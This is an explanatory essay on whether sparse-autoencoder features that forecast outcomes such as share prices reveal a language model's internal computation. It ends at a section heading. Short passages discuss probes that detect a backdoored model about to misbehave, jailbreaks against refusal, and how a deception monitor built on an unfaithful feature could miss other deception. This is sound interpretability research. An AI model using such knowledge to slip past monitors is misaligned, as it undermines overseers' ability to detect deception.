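# Does predicting real-world outcomes show that interpretability features reflect a model's internals?

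## Features, probes and three claims a correct prediction could support

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between input and output. One common approach splits the network's internal numbers into parts called features and gives each a descriptive name, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Some of these features also help predict things outside the network, such as share prices, diagnoses, deaths and human annotators' labels for a text. Successful predictions may reveal something about the network, or only about the data it processes.

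In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) ran Reuters news alerts about companies through Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model released by Google, and sorted several thousand of its features under 46 economic topics, including "Monetary Policy". A regression on the features then predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall, accurately enough for a simulated portfolio to make money. Monetary-policy features were not among the ten strongest predictors, but some appeared in larger sets of predictors.

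When a feature named "monetary policy" helps to forecast share prices, the result may show only that news about interest rates bears on share prices, which is a fact about news and markets. It may also show that the model's internal numbers preserve this part of the news. Or it may show that the model has a monetary-policy variable of its own and computes with it. We can't tell from the forecast alone which reading is right, especially since the regression made the forecast in this exercise, not the language model.

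### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It breaks the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the activation. Each activation has 3,584 numbers at the layer that Chen and colleagues studied.

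The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own combination of numbers. Geometrically, such a combination is a direction in the space of possible activations. A feature is such a direction, or a learned unit that stands for one, together with a meaning people have given it.

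Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, researchers must show that a unit has an effect in the network before calling it a feature. Most studies that predict outside facts use a looser sense, which leaves open whether the unit has such an effect.

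### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of units of which only a few are active at once. The language model itself stays unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, which looks like this if every feature direction has length one. An encoder turns the activation x into one number per feature:

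fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector as long as x, the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

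L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activity of the features. The researcher picks λ, the weight of the penalty.

A toy example with two numbers and three features shows the steps. Let x = (3, 4) and c = (0, 0), and let the feature directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose training produced the encoder vectors w₁ = (1, −1), w₂ = (−2, 1) and w₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with constants 0, 0 and −0.2.

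- Feature 1: 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Feature 2: −6 + 4 = −2, which also becomes 0.
- Feature 3: 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 4.8.

The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), slightly short of the original. The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.48, so the loss is 0.52.

The same directions could have rebuilt x exactly, as 3d₁ + 4d₂. The penalty, and therefore the loss, would then be 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. This loss is higher, so training pushes towards the solution with one active feature. Both solutions are correct descriptions of the vector (3, 4). The penalty decided between them, and the calculation did not use any information about what the network does with the vector afterwards.

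Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features may have missed up to 35% of it. Bricken and colleagues raise a more basic concern. Because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training data and have no bearing on the network's function.

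### How features get their names

An SAE produces features that have numbers but no labels. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues ranked texts this way and showed examples from the top 20 for each feature. Nearly all the texts that most strongly activated one feature mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named the feature after it.

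Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a model read samples of text that activate a feature and write a description of it. A model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other samples. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Descriptions that would look equally plausible on a chart can score very differently. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

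Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from names to features. They fixed their 46 topics first, had a GPT model write short journalistic phrases for each, and recorded which features the phrases activated. They assigned each feature to the topic for which it was both most active and most selective, which kept 7,278 of 131,072 features. The method suits an economist, but it compares a feature only with other economic topics, so a feature that responds more strongly to something outside economics can still get an economic name. As a check, they artificially raised the top three features of each topic while asking the model for three financial concepts. Features under "Derivatives" brought out words such as "option" and "straddle". This is good evidence for the names of each topic's leading features, but it provides little evidence about the thousands of other features.

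Even a well-chosen name describes a feature's strong activations better than its full range of activity. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script, a favourable case because a computer can recognise the script exactly. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which the feature was strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. The feature was also inactive on some Arabic prefixes, which activated a different feature instead. A regression that predicts share prices from features uses their weak activations as well as the strong ones on which their names are based.

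### Probes, and the difference between decodable and used

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and g converts the result into a prediction, such as a probability. Researchers train an SAE without labels, so it learns whichever features help reduce its loss, rather than a property they chose in advance.

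Probes can also take SAE features as input. The share-price regression is one such probe, and it predicts an external outcome (a fact outside the model). If a probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the property it predicts is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from the activations, whether or not the model does anything with it. The model uses a feature if changing that feature inside the model changes what the model goes on to compute. A decodable property can easily go unused, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

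Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the features aligned with a probe differ from those that affect the model's answer in one setting. They gave a Gemma model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and took a known probe for truth. They then ranked the SAE features at one layer by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 features were still missing from the model's top 100. Removing 16 features shared by both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped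 1%.

Some of this contrast comes from the selection method, since the shared features had to score high on sensitivity to qualify. The contrast is also smaller on held-out statements, at 12% against 8.5%. So the features the probe weighted most heavily did have some effect on the model, but a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to the size of that effect.

### Three claims

A correct prediction from a named feature could support any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

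1. The data claim: the inputs carry information about the outcome.
2. The decodability claim: that information can be recovered from the model's activations.
3. The mechanism claim: the model uses this feature, and the feature belongs to a faithful decomposition, meaning a set of features that match the variables the model's own computation reads and writes.

Evidence for the data claim need not involve the model. If word counts from the news alerts predict share prices on days that were not used to build the forecast, the alerts carry information about prices. Such a forecast picks up world structure, meaning regularities in the data that exist regardless of what any particular model has learned. The main danger is leakage, where the inputs reveal the outcome through something that would be missing in real use, such as a medical record that already mentions the treatment for the disease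 being predicted.

To support the decodability claim, researchers need a probe that works on new examples and some evidence that its accuracy reflects information in the activations rather than the probe's own learning. A very flexible probe can learn patterns that the activations do not hold in any useful form. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with a probe trained on random labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also counts a feature as represented only if predictions from the activations are better than those of a stated predictor that does not use them. Many forecasting results do not include that comparison.

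Testing the mechanism claim requires intervention. Researchers can remove a feature from the activations (ablation) or raise or lower it while the model runs (steering), then see what changes in the output. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected if the model relied on the feature. Barez and colleagues list three things to look for: removing the feature removes the behaviour, activating it alone produces the behaviour, and the effects match the feature's name without spilling over into other concepts. A null result is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

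Showing that a model uses a feature does not show that the feature belongs to a faithful decomposition of the model. Researchers have found a single direction that turns a model's refusals up or down, but Barez and colleagues note that this does not make the direction the only, or the complete, way the model represents refusal. Faithfulness is a property of a whole set of parts, so the tests for it are demanding. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a network's weights rather than its activations, requires that on any given input the remaining parts still compute the network's output after any combination of the causally unimportant ones is deleted. Accuracy at predicting an external outcome does not test this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with core components frozen at random values even matched fully trained ones at picking out labelled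 concepts.

### Who needs which claim

People who audit a model usually want to know why it behaves as it does and whether it will keep doing so. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that predicts deceptive answers, and the developer suppresses it. If the feature was only a correlate of deception, the model will still deceive, and the auditor can no longer use the feature to detect it. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about their own safety-relevant features. They caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and that a feature for deception might reflect only knowledge about lies.

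Monitoring requires less of a probe, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time, and it can do that by reading information the model never uses. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detected when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Decodability was enough for that task, but it remains enough only while the signal stays linked to the behaviour. If the link was never part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, further training or an unfamiliar kind of input can break it.

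A forecaster often needs only the data claim. The portfolio earns the same return whether its features are the model's own variables or an arbitrary recoding of the news, provided that there was no data leakage and the pattern lasts. Even a forecaster who wants to know which economic themes move prices is asking about news and markets. The features then need accurate names, but the model does not have to use them.

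## What prediction can and cannot establish in principle

Forecasting from a model's features takes three steps. The model computes activations H = f(X) from an input X, such as a news alert. An SAE turns the activations into features Z = g(H), and a probe uses the features to predict an outcome Y, such as whether a share price will rise. A short mathematical argument shows how much we can infer about the earlier steps from a correct prediction.

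### Processing cannot add information

The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are unrelated. If B is the result of a fair coin toss and A settles it, the mutual information is one bit. The chain from input to features obeys the data processing inequality:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove the right-hand half, split what X and H jointly convey about Y in two ways:

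I(X,H;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(H;Y | X) = I(H;Y) + I(X;Y | H)

The term I(H;Y | X) is the information about Y that H adds to X. It is zero because the model computes H from X alone. The term I(X;Y | H) cannot be negative, so I(H;Y) is at most I(X;Y). The same steps, with H in place of X and Z in place of H, prove the left-hand inequality.

If features predict an outcome on new examples, the inputs contain at least as much information about that outcome as the features do. Successful prediction is therefore evidence first of all about the data.

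Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the argument further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They considered probes that read grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, a mild assumption because activations can take an enormous number of values. The activations then determine the sentence, so they hold exactly the same information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure only a fact about language, not about BERT. The proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations.

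A network can change how easy the information is to extract. The name "Lagos" identifies one latitude, so the letters already contain that latitude in the sense of mutual information. But a probe trained only on the spellings and latitudes of other cities could not predict it. If a linear probe trained on the model's activations for those other cities can, training the model has probably made the information easier to extract.

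Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT cannot do worse, because its activations determine the word. In practice, it did better in only five languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes had too little training data to extract everything BERT's activations contained, so the results are consistent with the theory. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easily information can be extracted, though they admit that ease of extraction is hard to define.

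### The same forecast from different features

Even when the activations do hold the information, a linear probe may be unable to tell which features the model works with. Let A be any invertible matrix, so that Ah describes the activation h in new coordinates without losing anything. Then

w·h = wᵀh = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah)

where ᵀ marks a transpose and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Any forecast that a probe can make in the old coordinates, another probe can make in the new ones by adjusting its weights.

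Suppose h has two coordinates, the interest rate and the inflation rate, and a probe computes 3 × interest + 1 × inflation. An economist might instead describe the same vector by inflation and the real interest rate (interest minus inflation). The probe then becomes 3 × real rate + 4 × inflation. With interest at 5 and inflation at 2, the first version gives 15 + 2 = 17 and the second gives 9 + 8 = 17. Both descriptions use sensible quantities and always give the same forecast, but the model may use only one of them, or neither.

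This result assumes that the probe uses every coordinate and has no penalty on large weights. If the probe can use only one feature, the choice of coordinates matters. For example, an outcome that depends on the real rate needs one feature in the economist's description and two in the original. The one-feature limit favours whichever description suits the outcome being predicted, even if the model uses the other one.

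Penalties have a similar effect. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 10 in the first description and 25 in the second, so it may fit the two differently. But it gives the same forecasts for descriptions that differ only by a rotation, because rotations preserve that sum. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to zero, so even a rotation can change its forecasts.

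The result also doesn't cover SAE features, because an SAE's encoder is non-linear and loses information. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each type of encoder makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The ReLU encoder suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK encoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units, suits concepts that point in different directions and take up equal numbers of dimensions. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can therefore expose different concepts. If one forecasts better, that may be only because its assumptions suit the outcome better.

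A linear probe can predict better from a wide non-linear expansion of the activations than from the activations themselves. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, no weighted sum of the inputs with a cut-off gets all four cases right. With one more unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the outcome equals x₁ + x₂ − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The new unit adds no information, but it puts the existing information in a form that a linear probe can use. Enough ReLU units with random weights and constants also let a linear probe fit any labelling of the four cases. So when a probe on 131,072 SAE features beats one on 3,584 activations, the extra width and the non-linearity may account for the gain.

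### An unused feature that predicts perfectly

An activation can predict an outcome perfectly even if the model does not use it to compute its output. For example, a very small model receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. Its activations are h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Its output copies h₁ and ignores h₂, but the external outcome equals x₂.

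| Feature | Correct about the outcome | Correct about the model's output | Effect of flipping the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 90% | 100% | The output always flips |
| h₂ | 100% | 90% | None |

The feature that the model ignores predicts the outcome perfectly and provides one bit of information about it, while the feature that the model uses is right 90% of the time and provides 0.53 bits. Ranking features by predictive accuracy would wrongly place the ignored feature above the one the model uses.

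Predicting the model's own output is a better test here, but h₂ still scores 90% even though it has no effect on that output. That score depends on the inputs continuing to agree. If the inputs became independent, h₂ would predict the outcome as well as before but would predict the model's output no better than chance.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Real activations could contain many variables like h₂. A post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that methods which decompose each layer's activations in isolation will probably find "features of the activations", which help describe the activations' statistical pattern. The post contrasts these with "features of the model", which the model's own computations use, and suggests identifying them by looking for the decomposition that gives the whole model the simplest causal structure.

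One of its examples is a model with two numerical inputs. Every pair of inputs in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model has not learned this and treats the inputs as unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations will see the curve and may think it important. Real data contain far more such relationships than a finite model can learn to use, and many of the unused ones will show up in the activations, because activations are transformed data. An SAE could assign features to segments of the curve, and if position along the curve were related to some outside fact, those features would predict that fact.

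In another example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers of the model read colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four features will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. A probe for "blue" would still work perfectly by adding the blue-square and blue-circle features, so its accuracy would not show that the model has a separate variable for colour.

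One reader of the post objected that a researcher could notice the two-by-two pattern of colours and shapes without looking at later layers. The reply was that the pattern could be present even if the model did not use it. The sparsest description need not be the one the model uses, and the mismatch can go either way. With more colours and shapes, an SAE might well learn the separate properties while the model used the combinations.

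Another commenter thought that SAEs are valuable mostly because they make activations readable. On this view, knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" would already be a great achievement, even if the model divides up the concepts differently. Apollo Research replied that the same defence would apply to the raw activations, which are perfectly accurate and contain every feature in some combination, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to find the right combinations.

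Others noted that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, so they are a sensible place to start, and that researchers can check a candidate feature by changing it and watching the output. Even that check needs care, because the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the best direction for changing it. When asked, an author agreed that the post was not conclusive. Its examples show that a decomposition can fail without any sign of failure in the activations, but not how often this happens in real models.

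Such a failure could make a monitor unreliable. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* gives the hypothetical example of a language model that plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. An SAE finds a feature that is active during strategic deception in these games, but the model has no such variable. Its deception comes from a more general variable for power dynamics. A monitor based on the SAE feature would work in the games but miss other kinds of deception. The post proposes testing whether anyone can tell five real SAE features from five made-up ones with similar properties without using the dataset. If the real features belong to the model, its weights should act on them differently than on the made-up ones.

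### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) analyse this dispute using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", a general theory of causal evidence, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. On this ladder, evidence from one level cannot by itself justify a claim at a higher level. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round its safety training.

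| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
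| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have caused one on that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Even at the lowest level, these questions concern something the model does. A share price or a death is not part of the model's behaviour, so a feature that predicts one is associated only with the outside world. Drawing a conclusion about the model's behaviour from that association takes an additional step.

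Part of the problem is identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out other explanations. If activations at one layer predict refusal, an earlier layer may hold some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues say that training an SAE shows only that a sparse description reconstructs the activations well, and that other descriptions might do equally well. An automatically written description that predicts when a feature is active is also evidence of association. Neither result establishes that the features are the unique set of concepts behind the model's behaviour.

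*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between information that is merely decodable and information that the model uses. It cites research showing that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them, and that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important a property is to the model. It also reports that separately trained SAEs can disagree about individual features while agreeing about the wider subspaces those features occupy. We would expect this if the data determined the subspace but only partly determined the coordinates within it.

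Their paper also discusses the opposite inference, from how a model works to how the world works. Even if researchers have shown that a model forecasts some quantity through a particular mechanism, the world may not work that way, because a model can predict well through a different process from the one that generated its data. Hu and colleagues would treat the mechanism as a hypothesis to test with new data or experiments.

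### Earlier versions of the dispute

Neuroscientists debated this question before interpretability researchers did. They train classifiers to identify what a person is looking at from patterns of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They document this assumption in both individual studies and reviews, and argue that it is false.

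Their best example comes from the visual system, where other methods have established what some regions do. V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to the direction of movement. Fewer than half the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet one brain-imaging study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Someone judging by accuracy alone would have wrongly concluded that V1 was the region specialised for motion. The classifier apparently exploited a bias in the V1 signal that had little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

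Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "greedy" because they find any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes it. They are replying to defenders of decoding, who often argue that a linear classifier resembles what a single neuron could do with its inputs, so whatever the classifier reads should also be available to the brain. Researchers already distrust flexible non-linear classifiers because these can extract information in forms the brain could not use, and Ritchie and colleagues see a similar problem with linear ones. Their objection also applies to linear probes on language models.

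Failure to decode information from a brain region is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Imaging studies of macaques could not decode the identity of faces from a region where single-neuron recordings show that identity is strongly represented. A link to behaviour does not fully solve the problem, since a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues see promise in predicting detailed behaviour from the arrangement of the activity. In some experiments, for example, people responded more quickly to images whose activity patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary. Such evidence makes it harder to argue that the information is present in a form the brain cannot use.

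In machine learning, the parallel debate is about how to divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. Shapley values, a method from game theory, credit each input with the average change it makes to the expected output when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of treating the inputs not yet added. The interventional method fills them in while ignoring how they relate to the inputs already added, and the observational method estimates them from those inputs.

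The two-input model from earlier shows the difference. When both inputs are 1, it outputs 1, which is 0.5 above its average, and each method divides that 0.5 between the inputs. The interventional method gives all of it to x₁, the only input the model uses. Under the observational method, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because the inputs usually agree. The method therefore credits x₂ with 0.4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The average is 0.2, so x₂ gets two-fifths of the credit even though the model ignores it, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.3.

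The same thing happened with real health data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational method assigned it importance because it correlates with the model's inputs.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. The interventional method was far more useful for loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, because changing an input the model doesn't use leaves the prediction the same. The observational method did better on a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse model trained to predict the response tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, including some real causes. The observational method spreads credit across correlated genes, so it found more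 of the 40.

Specialists still disagree about which method should be the default. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some recommend the interventional method for almost everything, while others object that it tests models on combinations of inputs that never occur. Both groups accept that the methods measure different things. A feature that forecasts share prices receives observational credit, but it may be as irrelevant to the language model as body mass index was to the mortality model.

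### The case for taking success seriously

Unfaithful features could predict outcomes, but the argument so far has not shown that this is likely. There are good reasons to find successful prediction impressive.

If named features were arbitrary directions, a few of them should predict almost nothing. In a 3,584-dimensional space where activity varied equally in all directions, a random direction would typically have a correlation of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, with any given linear target, and the best of 131,072 random directions would reach only about 0.08. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes chance correlations larger. Still, when a single feature closely tracks a concept, or a few features predict outcomes well and were chosen by name before anyone looked at those outcomes, the decomposition captures something that most decompositions would not.

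Training a language model to predict text about the world also encourages it to find the variables that matter in the world and compute with them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. If they are right, a feature that matches the world's structure becomes more likely to match the model's structure too as models improve.

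To measure convergence, the researchers found the nearest neighbours of each item in a dataset according to two different models, then counted how many the models shared. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks resembled one another, while weak models differed more. The pattern also held between language and vision models, which they compared using captions and pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of capable vision models.

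Huh and colleagues offer two explanations, among others, for why different models form similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each additional task narrows the options. If a best representation exists, larger models are also more likely to be able to reach it. They also cite "Rosetta neurons", individual units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. This evidence is the most relevant to features because it suggests that the models share particular units as well as being similar overall.

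Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated these effects by shuffling which items corresponded to which. After they corrected for the effects, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, including between images and text.

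*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but sees no consensus about what they converge on. It adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation also depends on the input data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations.

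Convergence makes it more likely that models hold similar information, but apart from evidence like the Rosetta neurons, it does little to show which features they use. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so every item keeps the same neighbours. Two models could therefore agree perfectly on neighbours while their later layers use different directions.

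### Weighing success as evidence

Both sides of the argument fit into one ratio:

P(success | faithful) / P(success | not faithful)

This likelihood ratio is the probability of the successful prediction if the features match the model's variables, divided by its probability if they do not. Multiplying the prior odds of faithfulness by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, even an impressive prediction leaves the odds unchanged.

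Features can fail to be faithful in at least two ways. They might be arbitrary directions, or they might reflect real patterns in the data that the model does not use. Suppose, for illustration, that someone considers faithfulness and each of these two failures equally likely, and then sees a few named features predict an outcome well.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of success | Probability after |
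|---|---|---|---|
| The features match the model's variables | 33% | 0.90 | 49% |
| The features match patterns in the data only | 33% | 0.90 | 49% |
| The features are arbitrary directions | 33% | 0.05 | 3% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.475, or about 1.9, so successful prediction is evidence for faithfulness. All of this support comes from making arbitrary directions less likely. The odds between the model's variables and mere patterns in the data remain even. The argument from surprise is therefore correct about arbitrary directions, but it doesn't rule out mere patterns in the data, of which the curve and the unused input h₂ are examples.

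The ratio can even fall below 1. In the two-input model, a test that required 95% accuracy would reject h₁, the only feature the model uses, and accept h₂. Faithful features predict an outside fact well only if the model's own variables track it well.

How likely a prediction is to succeed without a faithful decomposition is partly an empirical question. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated several well-known decoding studies with static word vectors, which encode which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text but don't process words in context. The original researchers had decoded the locations of places and the death dates of historical figures from language models, and took the results as evidence that the models contain the ingredients of a world model.

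Much of what looked like a discovery about the models could be found in word associations alone. Averaged word vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variance in the coordinates of places, compared with 88% to 91% for the Llama-2 models in the original study. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 79%. Word vectors also separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models.

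The models' advantage over the word vectors is more informative than their total score. For places with a Wikipedia vector, the median error was 758 km for Llama-2-7B and 2,448 km for the word vectors, so the model holds more precise information. But most of its advantage in explained variance came from putting places in the right country, and it ordered places within countries only somewhat better than the vectors did. When Barenholtz held out an entire continent, probes on the language models and on the word vectors all did worse than guessing the continent's average location.

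The comparison with word vectors shows how well a probe can predict outcomes without the model. Researchers can run the same analysis on random networks and random directions to estimate how often unfaithful features from a network predict outcomes successfully. They need a further experiment to tell whether a feature is a variable the model uses or a pattern in the data that it doesn't use. The two possibilities must lead to different results in that experiment, which could involve changing the feature while the model runs.

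## Features that forecast stock returns

Share prices are hard to predict, so features that help predict them can seem to reveal something about the model they came from. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a language model's features to forecast share prices, and in separate experiments they changed some of the features while the model was running. The forecasts support different claims from the experiments that changed the features.

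### Selecting 7,278 features

Their SAE came from Google DeepMind, which had trained it on general text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Its 131,072 features cover cooking and sport as well as finance. To find the economic ones, Chen and colleagues calculated A, a feature's average activity on the phrases written for one of their 46 topics. From each A they subtracted the feature's average over all topics, and they set negative results to zero. They then rescaled what was left to add up to one. This gives π, the topic's share of the feature's above-average activity. The feature's score for the topic is

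s = A × π

Suppose a feature has an average activity of 6 on phrases about monetary policy, 2 on phrases about inflation and 0 on the other 44 topics. Its average over all 46 topics is 0.17. Monetary policy's share of the activity above that average is 0.76 and inflation's is 0.24, so their scores are 6 × 0.76 = 4.6 and 2 × 0.24 = 0.5. The feature gets the name "Monetary Policy", although it also responds to inflation.

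Chen and colleagues discarded features whose activity was spread over too many topics, though the limit still allowed a feature spread over about ten. Within each topic, they kept the top-scoring features until these made up 80% of the total score. They did not use the news alerts or share prices to select features, so the selection could not favour features that happened to predict returns.

### The forecast and the portfolio

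The news consisted of 2.1 million Reuters alerts about US-listed companies from 2015 to 2024, averaging 86 characters each. All were published outside normal trading hours, between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m. At the start of each year, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the previous four years of alerts. The regression converts a weighted sum of features into the probability that a company's share price rose over a three-day window around the alert. Because the data start in 2015, the test period is 2019 to 2024.

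In each test year, the regression estimated the probability of a rise for every new alert. Each day, a simulated portfolio bought the fifth of companies with the highest probabilities and sold short the fifth with the lowest, so it profited if the prices of the companies it sold short fell. It held these positions from the opening to the close of the next trading session.

Investors often judge such a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. For daily returns, the annual figure is

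Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return) / (standard deviation of daily returns)

because a year has about 252 trading days. A portfolio that gains 0.1% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a ratio of 3.2. A high ratio means that the gains are steady for their size, not that they are large.

The benchmark was the dense representation, meaning the original activation vector, which Chen and colleagues took from the model's final layer.

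| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio, companies weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size | Daily accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense representation | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| 100 features | 4.15 | 1.76 | 51.33% |
| 1,000 features | 4.45 | 1.92 | 51.33% |
| All 7,278 features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

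The accuracies look unimpressive compared with the Sharpe ratios. Only 48.7% of returns in the sample were positive, so someone who never predicted a rise would have been right about 51.3% of the time. This comparison is rough because the 51.3% is a share of alerts, while the accuracies are averages over companies and days. The portfolio can still do well because it trades only the companies at the two ends of the ranking and spreads its money over many small bets. The lower ratios in the third column suggest that much of the profit came from small companies.

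### Comparing the features with the dense representation

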